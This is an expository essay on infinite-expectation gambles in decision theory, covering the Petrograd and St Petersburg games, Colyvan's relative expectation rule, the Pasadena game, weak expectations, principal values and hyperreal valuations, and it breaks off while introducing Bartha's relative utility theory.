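# The Petrograd Game and Comparing Games with Infinite Expected Value

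## What is the Petrograd game, and how does Colyvan rank it above the St Petersburg game?

The Petrograd game is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose between options whose results are uncertain. The philosopher Mark Colyvan introduced it in *Relative Expectation Theory* (2008). For every outcome, it pays one unit more than a much older gamble, the St Petersburg game. (The city of St Petersburg was renamed Petrograd in 1914, and Colyvan jokes that his game is the old one after some twentieth-century inflation.) It is hard to see why anyone given the choice would take the St Petersburg game. Yet the standard theory of rational choice ranks the two equally, because both have an infinite expected value. Colyvan's paper proposes a way of comparing options that ranks the Petrograd game higher.

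### Utility, states and expected value

Decision theorists measure how good an outcome is in units of utility. Utility differs from money, since a second million may benefit a person much less than the first. The way outcomes trade off against chances determines the scale. In an example from Goodsell's *Unbounded Utility* (2023), an outcome of utility 6 is twice as important as one of utility 3, in the sense that a quarter chance of the first contributes as much to a gamble as a half chance of the second. All payoffs below are in units of utility.

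A state is one complete way the uncertain facts could turn out. A bet on a fair coin toss has two states, heads and tails. An option assigns a payoff to every state, and its expected value, or expectation, is the sum of those payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of its state. A ticket that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of 5. Under the standard theory, people should choose the option with the highest expected value.

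### The St Petersburg game

Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads for the first time. If that takes n tosses, the player receives 2^n units: 2 for heads on the first toss, 4 if the first heads comes on the second, 8 if it comes on the third, and so on. There is one state for each toss on which the first heads might come, and the probability of the nth state is 1/2^n. The payoff doubles from one state to the next while the probability halves, so every state adds the same amount to the expected value:

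1/2 · 2 + 1/4 · 4 + 1/8 · 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

Every prize is finite, and the player will probably win a small one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out that the chance of winning no more than 2 units is one half, and the chance of winning no more than 4 is three quarters. The expected value becomes infinite only when one adds up the contributions of infinitely many states.

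Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the St Petersburg problem in a letter of 1713. It takes its name from the journal of the St Petersburg academy, where his cousin Daniel published an answer in 1738. They were concerned with how much a player should pay to play. If expected value measures what a game is worth, a player should pay any finite sum to play once, which seems absurd. Daniel answered that extra money matters less to people who already have a lot of it. That works for prizes in money, but not for the modern version, in which the payoffs are already in utility.

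The argument for the high price needs few assumptions. Following earlier work by Alan Hájek and Harris Nover, Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, consider a version of the game that stops after n tosses and pays nothing if no heads has come up by then. This shortened game has an expected value of n. The full game never pays less than the shortened one and sometimes pays more, so it is worth more than n. Since n can be any number of tosses, the full game is worth more than every finite sum. Many writers on the St Petersburg game try to avoid this conclusion, for instance by capping utility or ignoring very small probabilities. Colyvan sets the price aside and asks how to compare the game with another that also has an infinite expected value.

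### One unit more in every state

Suppose that a single run of tosses settles both games, and that the player must choose one of them before the tossing starts.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … | 1/2^n |
| St Petersburg pays | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … | 2^n |
| Petrograd pays | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 | … | 2^n + 1 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … | 1 |

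The expected value of the Petrograd game is 1.5 + 1.25 + 1.125 + …, in which every term is larger than 1, so this sum is infinite too. After ten terms, the St Petersburg sum is 10 and the Petrograd sum is just over 10.999. After N terms, the Petrograd sum is ahead by 1 − 1/2^N, which grows towards 1 as N increases. But both sums eventually pass every finite number, and the usual number system has only one positive infinity, so both games have the same expected value. Subtracting one expected value from the other doesn't recover the difference, because ∞ − ∞ is undefined.

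Expected value also fails to distinguish options that differ much more obviously. Ord (2025) notes in *Evaluating the Infinite* that a half chance of a St Petersburg ticket has the same expected value, +∞, as the ticket itself, and so does a ticket with every payoff doubled. Meacham points out in *Difference Minimizing Theory* that, on the standard theory, a player may choose either the Petrograd game or the St Petersburg game.

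One could accept that the games are tied, since infinity plus one is still infinity. A defender of the tie might say that anyone who thinks the Petrograd game better has been misled by naive intuitions that treat infinity as a very large ordinary number. Colyvan replies that the preference doesn't rely on infinity. The tossing ends with probability 1, and whichever toss ends it, the Petrograd game pays one more than the finite amount the St Petersburg game pays, for example 9 instead of 8.

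The reply is a good one, and it shifts the burden of proof to the other side. Averaging over all the states makes both expected values infinite, which produces the tie. This tie does not show that the games are equally good. Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014), in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, point out that an infinite value establishes only that an option is better than anything with a finite value. It does not establish how two options with infinite value compare.

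Colyvan's reply relies on statewise dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it pays at least as much in every state and more in some. He had already relied on dominance in *No Expectations* (2006), which discusses the Pasadena game, whose gains and losses alternate in such a way that it has no expected value, finite or infinite. He argued that dominance reasoning can give the correct result where the standard theory fails, and that adopting it would largely overcome the theory's limitation.

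Stochastic dominance is similar to statewise dominance but ignores which state produces which payoff. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every payoff level, it is at least as likely to pay at least that much, and for some level it is more likely to. For example, suppose one bet pays 3 on heads and 1 on tails, and a second bet on the same toss pays nothing on heads and 2 on tails. Neither bet statewise dominates the other, because the first pays more on heads and the second pays more on tails. But the first bet is certain to pay at least 1, while the second has only a half chance of doing so. Both have a half chance of paying at least 2, and only the first can pay 3. The first bet therefore stochastically dominates the second. The Petrograd game dominates the St Petersburg game both statewise and stochastically.

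### Where dominance runs out

Dominance is a fragile basis for the ranking, since changing the payoff in a single state can remove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant called the Petrogradskij game, which pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game unless the first heads comes on toss 100, in which case it pays one unit less. The probability of that state is 1/2^100, less than one in 10^30, but it still prevents the Petrogradskij game from statewise dominating the St Petersburg game.

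Stochastic dominance doesn't rank the Petrogradskij game above the St Petersburg game either. The St Petersburg game pays at least 2^100 units if the first heads comes on toss 100 or later, which has probability 1/2^99. The Petrogradskij game pays one unit less than 2^100 on toss 100, so it reaches that amount only if the first heads comes on toss 101 or later, which is half as likely, with probability 1/2^100. But the Petrogradskij game always pays at least 3 units, while the St Petersburg game does so only half the time. Neither game therefore dominates the other, and a player who relies on dominance alone has no more guidance than the standard theory gives.

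The Encyclopedia still prefers the Petrogradskij game because the player is almost certain to be better off with it. That is true, but it can't be the full explanation, because a game can seem better even when its worse outcome is the most likely one. Vallentyne and Lauwers give an example that pays 1.8 if it ends on the first toss, where the St Petersburg game pays 2, and one unit more than the St Petersburg game if it ends later. A player who picks it will be worse off half the time. Vallentyne and Lauwers still find it extremely plausible that this game is better, presumably because the possible loss is a fifth of the equally likely gain.

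A game that is almost certain to pay more can also be the worse choice. Imagine a game that pays one unit more than St Petersburg on every toss except the hundredth, where the player loses 2^100 units instead of winning them. The chance of regretting the choice is again less than one in 10^30. But the shortfall on that toss is 2^101 units, and its probability is 1/2^100, so the expected loss is 2 units, while the expected gain from all the other tosses is just under 1. The St Petersburg game is therefore better for anyone who weighs payoffs by their probabilities, as the standard theory does in ordinary cases. Counting the states in which an option pays more, or adding up their probabilities, leaves out the size of the differences in payoff.

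### Colyvan's rule

The standard theory averages the payoffs of each option and then compares the averages. Colyvan does these steps in the opposite order. He first takes the difference between the two options in each state, and then averages the differences. Let A pay aᵢ and B pay bᵢ in state i, and let pᵢ be the probability of that state. The relative expected utility of A over B is

REU(A, B) = Σ pᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

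with the sum running over all the states, whether there are finitely or infinitely many of them. If the result is positive, A is better; if it is negative, B is better; if it is zero, they are equally good. Colyvan calls this relative expectation theory.

The Petrograd game pays 1 more than the St Petersburg game in every outcome, so the probability-weighted sum of the differences is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The sum is finite because the 2^n in one game's payoff cancels the 2^n in the other's before the outcomes are added together.

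For the Petrogradskij game the difference is +1 in every state but the hundredth. Those states have a combined probability of 1 − 1/2^100. The hundredth state contributes −1/2^100. The total is therefore

(1 − 1/2^100) − 1/2^100 = 1 − 1/2^99

The Encyclopedia's entry gives 1 − 1/2^100, which would be correct for a game that tied with St Petersburg on toss 100, but the ranking is the same either way. In the example from Vallentyne and Lauwers, the first toss contributes −0.1 and all the others together contribute 0.5, for a total of 0.4 in favour of the altered game. For the game with the huge loss on toss 100, the total is a little below −1, so it ranks below the St Petersburg game.

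Vallentyne and Lauwers, who endorse and extend Colyvan's rule, explain what it means for one infinitely valuable game to be worth, for example, 0.4 units more than another. Game A is worth n units more than game B when A is exactly as good as B would be with n units added to each of its payoffs. This definition doesn't require infinity plus 0.4 to be greater than infinity. The difference in value sets a price for exchanging the games, so someone holding a St Petersburg ticket should be willing to pay up to one unit to swap it for a Petrograd ticket.

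The formula applies only if both options have payoffs defined over the same states, as they do when one coin settles both games. The states must also have the same probabilities whichever option the player chooses, as Meacham's statement of the rule requires. Suppose the house tosses a fair coin for anyone who picks the St Petersburg game but a two-headed coin for anyone who picks the Petrograd game. The Petrograd game still pays one unit more in every state, but it now yields 3 units for certain, while the St Petersburg game still has an infinite expected value. The first state has probability 1 if the player picks the Petrograd game and 1/2 if the player picks the St Petersburg game, so there is no single p₁ to put into the formula. Colyvan's original dominance argument needs the same condition, because applying it here would wrongly rank the Petrograd game higher.

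Within those limits the rule keeps what was attractive about its predecessors. When both options have finite expected values, one can split the sum of differences into two separate sums:

Σ pᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) = Σ pᵢaᵢ − Σ pᵢbᵢ

The right-hand side is the expected value of A minus the expected value of B, so the sign of the relative expectation shows which option has the higher expected value, and the old theory and the new one agree. The split fails only when it would leave ∞ − ∞ on the right, and in the Petrograd case the left-hand side is still well defined. The rule also respects statewise dominance. If A pays at least as much as B in every state, no term on the left is negative, and if A also pays more in some state with positive probability, the sum is positive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) notes that the rule agrees with the old theory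 when there are finitely many states, and that it agrees with dominance.

Colyvan's relative expectations rule does not resolve the old puzzle that paying a fortune to play the St Petersburg game can seem absurd. When the game is compared with a sure million units, the differences are negative for the first nineteen tosses and positive from the twentieth on, and the positive ones sum to infinity. The rule therefore still ranks the game above the million, and would rank it above any other finite sum.

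A further worry applies to any method that works on pairs. Expected value gives each option a score of its own, and scores cannot run in a circle. Colyvan's rule gives a number to a pair of games and none to either game alone, so one might fear results like those in a sports league, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With finite relative values this cannot happen. In every state, the difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. Averaging over the states preserves the addition:

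REU(A, C) = REU(A, B) + REU(B, C)

The Petrograd games illustrate how relative values add. The Petrograd game pays 2 units more than the Petrogradskij game if play ends on toss 100, and the same otherwise, so its relative value over the Petrogradskij game is 2/2^100, or 1/2^99. The relative value of the Petrogradskij game over the St Petersburg game is 1 − 1/2^99. The two values add up to 1, the figure already found for Petrograd over St Petersburg. The ranking cannot form a circle, because the relative values around it would all be positive, yet they would have to add up to the value of a game over itself, which is zero.

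Consistency and agreement with familiar cases do not prove that the rule is right. Goodsell grants that proposals of this kind are plausibly true but thinks it unreasonable to take them as primitive assumptions of decision theory. He thinks they need support from axioms more obvious than the rules themselves, and complains that their defenders have generally failed to supply decisive arguments. He reports with some surprise that his own axiomatic theories vindicate much of what Colyvan wrote. In a later paper, *Making Ado Without Expectations*, Colyvan and Hájek conclude that the rule goes some way towards solving the problems in this area but does not solve all of them.

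## Can a game without a finite expectation be given a value of its own?

Colyvan's comparisons are enough for choosing between two tickets, but a player may also want to know what a single ticket is worth. In ordinary cases, that is its expected value. Several philosophers have tried to extend expected value to games where it is infinite or undefined. Much of this work began with a game that is harder to value than the St Petersburg game.

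### The Pasadena game

Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced the Pasadena game in 2004. Someone again tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads, on toss n. The player receives 2^n/n units if n is odd and pays 2^n/n units if n is even. Nover and Hájek's Altadena game adds one unit to every payoff.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
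| Pasadena pays | 2 | −2 | 8/3 | −4 | 32/5 |
| Probability × Pasadena payoff | 1 | −1/2 | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1/5 |
| Altadena pays | 3 | −1 | 11/3 | −3 | 37/5 |

Adding up the Pasadena game's contributions in the order of the tosses gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … = ln 2 ≈ 0.693

so the game seems to be worth about 0.69 units. But the total depends on the order of addition. Taking one positive term and then two negative ones uses every term exactly once and gives half as much:

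1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + … = ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.347

Reordering the terms can produce any total. The positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms alone to minus infinity. To reach 10, one adds positive terms until the total passes 10, then negative terms until it drops below 10, and so on. Because the terms shrink towards zero, the total converges to 10.

Nover and Hájek called this a paradox because the game is precisely defined. Every state has a definite probability and a finite payoff, and listing the payoffs in a different order doesn't change the game. Yet the standard theory doesn't determine whether to play it, although it does at least rank the St Petersburg game above every sure payoff.

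Colyvan's relative expectation theory can compare the Pasadena game with some other games, but not with declining to play. The Altadena game pays one unit more than the Pasadena game in every state, so the theory ranks it higher by exactly 1. But when the alternative is not playing, the differences in payoff are just the Pasadena payoffs. Their expected value depends on the order in which the terms are added, so the theory gives no ranking.

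One could insist that the terms of the expectation should be summed in the order of the tosses. Baker (2007), in *Putting Expectations in Order*, argued that decision theory is rightly sensitive to order, and that the problem is too many conflicting verdicts rather than a missing one. Nover and Hájek had denied that any order is privileged, and Sprenger and Heesen (2011), in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, find their case convincing. It is hard to see why the order of the tosses should matter to the player, since a casino could replace the coin with a wheel whose sectors cover 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of the rim, with the Pasadena payoffs written on them. A single spin would then determine the payoff, and no sector would come before any other.

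Adding the contributions in toss order doesn't always produce a total. Baker described an alternating St Petersburg game, which he considered a genuine paradox. In one version the payoffs are −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on, so the contributions to the expectation are −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on, and the running total alternates between −1 and 0 forever.

### Any finite value fits the standard axioms

In 2008 Terrence Fine proved that the standard axioms of decision theory permit any finite values for the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg games. Someone could value them at 1,000, 10 and 5 units respectively without violating any of the axioms. The axioms fix the value of any finite mixture of gambles whose values they already fix. But the Pasadena game is not a finite mixture of gambles with finite expected values, so the axioms don't tie its value to theirs.

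Fine's theorem shows that the games are not contradictory. It also shows that the axioms are weak enough to let a person prefer the Pasadena game to the Altadena game, even though the Altadena game is better in every state. In *Complex Expectations* (2008), Hájek and Nover took this to refute the standard theory and called for new axioms.

### Weak expectations

Easwaran (2008), in *Strong and weak expectations*, looked for a further constraint in what happens when someone plays a game many times. For a game with a finite expected value, two theorems describe the average payoff per play. The strong law of large numbers states that, with probability one, the average eventually stays within any given distance of the expected value. The weak law states that the probability of the average being more than a given distance from the expected value after N plays tends to zero as N grows. The weak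 law alone would allow the average to keep straying far from the expected value forever, provided this became rare enough.

The average payoff of the Pasadena game never settles in the strong sense. Easwaran proved that, with probability one, it will at some time rise above any number one cares to name and at some time fall below any number. At any particular late moment, however, it is very probably close to ln 2. He calls a number with this property the game's weak expectation. (The mathematics is older: *The mean* (2012) traces it to Kolmogorov.)

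A game has a weak expectation if it meets two conditions. First, x · P(|payoff| > x) must tend to zero as x grows. Second, the expected value calculated without payoffs larger than x in size must approach a limit, which is the weak expectation. The first condition is easier to understand if x is the number of plays, N. Then N · P(|payoff| > N) is the expected number of payoffs larger than N in size, each of which moves the average over N plays by more than one unit. If that number tends to zero, a single payoff will probably not move the average that much when N is large.

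In the Pasadena game, let x = 2^k/k, the size of the payoff if the first heads comes on toss k. The payoffs grow in size with each toss, except that the first two are equal, so a payoff larger than x requires the first heads to come after toss k. This has probability 1/2^k, and multiplying it by x gives 1/k. For x between one payoff size and the next, the product stays below 2/(k + 1), so it tends to zero, though slowly. The expected number of payoffs larger than a thousand in a thousand plays is about 0.12, and the expected number larger than a million in a million plays is about 0.06. Leaving out payoffs larger than x gives a partial sum in toss order, which tends to ln 2 as x grows. The Altadena game gets the value 1 + ln 2, which is correctly 1 more than the Pasadena game's value.

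The St Petersburg game has no weak expectation. A game has one only if x times the probability of winning more than x approaches zero as x grows. The St Petersburg game pays more than 2^k with probability 1/2^k, so this product is 1 whenever x is a power of 2, and it never falls below 1 for values in between. The average payoff over N plays grows roughly like log₂ N, to about 10 after a thousand plays and 20 after a million. The average for the Petrograd game on the same tosses is always exactly one unit higher, so it also grows without limit and the game has no weak expectation either.

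### Why should the long run fix the price of one play?

Easwaran argued that a person who keeps buying plays at slightly more than the weak expectation will very probably end up behind, and that she should therefore use the weak expectation to guide her decision about a single play too. This step from many plays to one matters little for ordinary games, where the axioms already support the expected value, but in the Pasadena game the argument depends entirely on it.

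Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, constructed a modified Pasadena game and argued that its weak expectation is a very poor measure of a single play. He concluded that nobody should use it to value one play without further information. If his only objection were that a typical play ends far from the weak expectation, it would also count against ordinary expected values. For example, a ticket with a one in 100,000 chance of paying a million units has an expected value of 10 units, though almost everyone who holds one gets nothing.

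Sprenger and Heesen object to the words "very probably". Acting on what will very probably happen means neglecting outcomes with a tiny probability, and the value of the Pasadena game depends on those outcomes. Suppose someone playing the game once ignores every loss from toss 20 onwards. These losses have a combined probability of only 1 in 786,432, but without them the game has an infinite expected value, because the remaining gains still add up to infinity. Ignoring the late gains instead makes the expected value minus infinity. A defender of weak expectations could insist on ignoring large gains and large losses evenly, but Sprenger and Heesen reply that this assumes what the defender was supposed to prove, because it picks out a privileged set of outcomes to neglect, much as Baker picks out a privileged order.

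Sprenger and Heesen treat the payoffs as money and assume that the utility a person can get from money has an upper and a lower limit. Different people may then put different prices on a single Pasadena game. But Sprenger and Heesen prove that, as the number of plays grows, everyone's price for the *average* payoff approaches ln 2 dollars, which explains why ln 2 seems compelling. The result doesn't settle what a game is worth when its payoffs are in units of utility, because the assumption that utility is limited rules such games out.

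A different argument for ln 2 does not use repeated plays. In *Symmetries of Value*, Goodsell (2025) assumes that the ranking of gambles stays the same when one adds a constant to every payoff or multiplies every payoff by a positive number, and that it reverses when one swaps gains and losses. He applies this to the alternating St Petersburg game, with payoffs −2, 4, −8 and so on. Half the time the game ends at once with −2. Otherwise the player faces the same game again with every payoff multiplied by −2. Suppose the game were better than a sure −1/2. Then the game multiplied by −2 would be worse than a sure 1, so the whole game would be worse than an even chance of −2 or 1, which is worth −1/2. This is a contradiction, and supposing that the game is worse than −1/2 also leads to one, so the game must be worth exactly −1/2.

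With a further axiom of continuity, Goodsell derives a value of exactly ln 2 for the Pasadena game. He also derives Colyvan's rule. These new axioms look like the kind that Hájek and Nover asked for, and they seem to me to support ln 2 better than the long run does. The main premise to doubt is that any two gambles are comparable. Someone who thinks that the alternating game is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to a sure −1/2 can resist the proof. The method doesn't give the St Petersburg game a finite value, because splitting that game at the first toss in the same way would require its value v to satisfy v = 1 + v.

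### Principal values

In *Principal Values and Weak Expectations* (2014), Easwaran dropped the requirement that large payoffs be so rare. A game's principal value is the limit of its expected value when we leave out payoffs larger in size than a cutoff and raise the cutoff without end. The Arroyo game, which Goodsell takes from Paul Bartha, has a principal value of ln 2 but no weak expectation. It pays 2, −3, 4, −5 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. Its contributions are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, the same as in the Pasadena game. But the probability of a payoff larger than x in size is 1/x for every whole number x above 1, so the product in Easwaran's first condition stays at 1, which rules out a weak expectation.

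Principal values alone can fail to give a game a value after a constant is added to every payoff. In one example, a second coin decides whether the player wins or loses the St Petersburg prize. Gains and losses cancel at every cutoff, so the principal value is 0. Adding 1 to every payoff should raise the value to 1. But a cutoff at 2^k leaves out the gain of 2^k + 1 and keeps the loss of 2^k − 1, and this unmatched loss contributes almost −1/2. The total is therefore close to 1/2 at these cutoffs and close to 1 at slightly higher ones, however large the cutoffs become, so the new game has no principal value.

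Easwaran holds that adding a constant to every payoff should add the same constant to the game's value. He therefore requires stable tails, meaning that the payoffs within any fixed distance of the cutoff must contribute less and less to the expectation as the cutoff rises. The game with the second coin fails this condition, but the Arroyo game meets it because the chance of a payoff close to x shrinks like 1/x², so the contribution of such payoffs shrinks like 1/x.

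Many games still have no value. Wilkinson (2024) shows in *Flummoxing expectations* that the proposed extensions of expected value often fail to rank options even when the right ranking seems obvious. He argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that such cases also arise outside thought experiments, since our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution of this kind over the total value of humanity's future.

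### Weak expectations of differences

Vallentyne and Lauwers combine Easwaran's idea with Colyvan's by taking the weak expectation of the payoff differences between two games in each state. This ranks pairs that neither method can rank alone. Suppose one ticket pays the St Petersburg prize, and another pays that prize plus the Pasadena payoff on the same tosses. Neither ticket has a weak expectation, because both average payoffs grow without limit. Colyvan's rule can't rank them either, because the differences are the Pasadena payoffs, which have no expected value. But those payoffs have a weak expectation of ln 2, so the second ticket is better by that amount. Petrograd always pays 1 more than St Petersburg, so the combined theory ranks it higher, as Colyvan's does.

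They also allow values to be intervals. A game may meet the condition on large payoffs while its expected value up to the cutoff keeps moving between, for example, 1 and 2. The average payoff then stays near that range with probability tending to one, without approaching any single number in it. If the interval for the difference between two games lies entirely above zero, the first game is better.

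### An infinite value for the St Petersburg game

Ord gives the St Petersburg game a value of its own by using the hyperreals, a number system with many infinite numbers, each represented by a sequence of ordinary numbers. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents the infinite number ω, and 2, 4, 6, … represents 2ω. Where the standard theory replaces a growing series of running totals with the single symbol ∞, Ord keeps the whole sequence of totals and treats it as the value.

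To calculate an expected value, Ord goes through the payoff levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, adding each level multiplied by its probability. The St Petersburg game pays only powers of two, and each of them adds 1, so the running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …. This sequence represents log₂(ω) rounded down, which is infinite but much smaller than ω. A half chance of playing the game is worth half as much, as one would hope. Ord notes that adding the contributions toss by toss would give ω instead, so his values depend on the procedure.

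Going through the payoffs level by level amounts to raising a cutoff, and the Petrograd game shows a weakness in this method. If payoffs above 2^k are left out, the St Petersburg game scores k, but the Petrograd game scores only k − 1/2^(k−1), because its payoff of 2^k + 1 is just above the cutoff. When the cutoff is anywhere from 2^k + 1 to just below the next power of two, the Petrograd game is ahead by almost 1, so the ranking of the two games depends on the cutoff.

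| Largest payoff counted | St Petersburg | Petrograd | Petrograd's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 2.75 | −0.25 |
| 9 to 15 | 3 | 3.875 | 0.875 |
| 16 | 4 | 3.875 | −0.125 |
| 17 to 31 | 4 | 4.9375 | 0.9375 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 9.998 | −0.002 |
| 1,025 to 2,047 | 10 | 10.999 | 0.999 |

The lead changes sign at every power of two, so which hyperreal is larger depends on which positions in the sequences count. An ultrafilter, a device used in constructing the hyperreals, settles this by treating some sets of positions as "large". Any set that lacks only finitely many positions is large. The powers of two and the remaining numbers are both infinite sets, so either one may be the large set, depending on the ultrafilter. If the powers of two are large, the Petrograd game is worth infinitesimally *less* than the St Petersburg game, although it pays more in every state. Ord asserts only what holds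 on every ultrafilter, so by his own standard it is indeterminate which game is better. He intends his values to agree with rankings such as Colyvan's, but they do not agree for this pair of games.

Ord acknowledges that his sums change when payoffs shift along the scale, and that his theory can't cleanly derive that doubling every payoff makes a game twice as good. As a remedy, he suggests lining up the states from the lowest payoff to the highest, giving each a length equal to its probability, and adding up the payoffs along this line from 0 to 1. His rule for such sums stops 1/ω short of the end. This solves the Petrograd problem, because the Petrograd payoff is one unit higher than the St. Petersburg payoff at every point on the line, which makes the game worth 1 − 1/ω more on every ultrafilter. Ord presents the idea as promising but has not yet worked it out in full.

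Another repair uses ordinary numbers and reduces payoffs above the cutoff to the cutoff instead of leaving them out. With a cap of 8, the St Petersburg game has an expected value of 4 and the Petrograd game 4.75. With a cap of 1,024, the Petrograd game's lead is 0.998, and as the cap rises the lead approaches 1 and never turns negative. Capping both payoffs never widens the gap between them in any state, so the capped lead approaches Colyvan's figure whenever the difference between two games' payoffs has a finite expected value. But both capped expected values still grow without limit as the cap rises, so the repair compares the two games reliably but gives neither a finite value.

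## Does the ranking survive when the two games use different coins?

So far, the same coin tosses have determined the payoffs of both the Petrograd and St Petersburg games. Suppose instead that a casino tosses a fair red coin for the Petrograd game and a fair blue coin for the St Petersburg game. The Petrograd game still offers the same payoffs with the same probabilities, so the change doesn't seem like a reason to choose differently. But a state now includes how both coins land, and in many states the Petrograd game pays less than the St Petersburg game. For example, if the red coin first lands heads on toss one and the blue coin on toss three, the Petrograd game pays 3 and the St Petersburg game pays 8.

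### Infinite gains and infinite losses

Each cell of this table gives the Petrograd payoff minus the St Petersburg payoff. The state in which the red coin first lands heads on toss m and the blue coin on toss n has probability 1/2^(m+n).

| | Blue 1 | Blue 2 | Blue 3 | Blue 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 1 | 1 | −1 | −5 | −13 | … |
| Red 2 | 3 | 1 | −3 | −11 | … |
| Red 3 | 7 | 5 | 1 | −7 | … |
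| Red 4 | 15 | 13 | 9 | 1 | … |

The Petrograd game pays more with probability 2/3, but Colyvan's rule depends on the average difference in payoffs. Multiplying the differences in the top row by their probabilities gives 1/4, −1/8, −5/16, −13/32 and so on. These terms approach −1/2, so the row adds up to minus infinity, as does every other row. The left column gives 1/4, 3/8, 7/16, 15/32 and so on, which adds up to plus infinity, as does every other column. The relative expectation is therefore undefined, so the rule gives no ranking. Meacham raises this problem for the Altadena and Pasadena games and finds the result implausible. The rule also fails to rank two St Petersburg tickets on separate coins as equally good.

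Weak expectations and principal values don't help. Large differences are too common for the difference to have a weak expectation. It has no principal value either, because if we leave out differences above a cutoff and keep raising the cutoff, the total keeps returning to both about 1/2 and about 1.

Stochastic dominance still ranks the Petrograd game above the St Petersburg game when they use different coins, because it doesn't depend on which states produce the payoffs. But even with a shared coin, it doesn't rank the Petrogradskij game, which pays one unit less than St Petersburg on toss 100, above the St Petersburg game. With different coins, Colyvan's rule doesn't rank that pair either.

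On a shared coin, the Petrograd game's average payoff is exactly 1 higher than the St Petersburg game's after any number of plays. On separate coins, repeated play doesn't bring out this advantage, because the two players have different luck and it never averages out. This follows from a theorem that Anders Martin-Löf proved in 1985, which *The dimension of the St. Petersburg game* (Kern and Wedrich, 2013) describes as the first of its kind for the St Petersburg game. *Asymptotic behavior of the generalized St. Petersburg sum conditioned on its maximum* (2013) states the theorem as follows: if S is the total payoff from 2^k plays, then S/2^k − k converges in distribution as k grows. The average payoff grows with k, but its distribution around k approaches a fixed shape instead of narrowing to a single value.

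Subtracting one player's average from the other's cancels the k. The gap between the averages therefore approaches a distribution that is symmetric about 1. Rare large payoffs keep that distribution spread out, so the St Petersburg player's chance of being ahead never shrinks to zero. In 1,024 plays of the St Petersburg game, the chance of at least one payoff of 8,192 or more is about 22 per cent, and one such payoff adds at least 8 to the average. In 1,048,576 plays, the chance of a payoff large enough to add at least 8 is still about 22 per cent.

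### Changing odds and bonus games

Colyvan's rule also gives no ranking when the choice changes the odds, as with the house's two-headed coin. Meacham describes a friend who tosses a fair coin if you take a small bet, but a coin with a two-thirds chance of tails if you take a big one. The small bet wins 1 unit on tails and loses 1 on heads, and the big bet doubles both amounts. The big bet has an expected value of 2/3 and the small bet 0, so the standard theory ranks the big one higher, but Colyvan's rule doesn't apply.

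Each state could specify how both the fair coin and the biased coin would land. That works for these bets, but for games with infinite expected value it brings back the problem of separate coins. In the Moscow game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Martin Peterson, the coin lands heads with probability 0.4 and the payoff is again 2^n. Long runs of tails are more likely than with a fair coin, so the Moscow game looks better than the St Petersburg game, but their relative expectation is undefined.

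The Moscow game stochastically dominates the St Petersburg game. Contrary to what the Encyclopedia suggests, it would still do so if it paid one unit less than the St Petersburg game on toss 100, because its chance of lasting beyond toss 100 is tens of millions of times the St Petersburg game's chance of reaching it. Cutting the Moscow payoff on the first toss from 2 to 1 would remove the dominance, because the St Petersburg game always pays at least 2.

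Peterson's Leningrad and Leningradskij games cause problems for the ranking even when the games share a coin. Each adds another play of the St Petersburg game as a bonus to one of that game's payoffs.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
| Leningrad pays | 2 | 4 | 8 + bonus | 16 | … |
| Leningradskij pays | 2 | 4 + bonus | 8 | 16 | … |

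The Leningradskij game seems clearly better than the Leningrad game because it gives twice the chance of the same bonus, but the relative expectation contains ∞ − ∞ if we count the bonus as infinitely valuable. Playing out the bonus makes every payoff finite, but each of the infinitely many possible bonus prizes then contributes 1/4 in favour of Leningradskij and 1/8 in favour of Leningrad, so both totals are infinite. Stochastic dominance gives no ranking either, because Leningradskij has the better chance of paying at least 5 units (1/2 against 1/4), while Leningrad has the better chance of paying at least 10 (1/4 against 3/16).

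### Matching states and measuring with lotteries

Colyvan and Hájek suggest matching states that have equal probability. They compare a bet that pays 5 if a coin lands heads with one that pays 6 if a die lands on an even number. Matching heads with even and tails with odd puts the die bet ahead by half a unit on average. Likewise, one can match "first heads on toss n" for the red coin with the same outcome for the blue coin. The Petrograd game then pays 1 more in every matched pair, so it is again better by 1.

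Meacham objects that nothing requires us to divide up the states this way. We could equally well use states that specify how both coins land, and then the relative expectation is undefined. He adds that slightly changing one coin's probabilities would leave no equally probable states to match, though such a small change should not appreciably affect the choice.

A slight bias in the red coin matters a great deal for the Petrograd game. If the coin lands heads 50.1 per cent of the time, the game has an expected value of only 502, and the St Petersburg game is infinitely better. To illustrate Meacham's point, suppose instead that a wheel replaces the red coin, giving the first two payoffs probabilities of 0.501 and 0.249 and leaving the others unchanged. The Petrograd game loses only 0.002 units, but two of its states no longer have a match in the St Petersburg game.

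Bartha (2016), in *Making Do Without Expectations*, avoids matching states altogether. His relative utility theory measures an option x against a better option y, which serves as a measuring stick, and a base point z:

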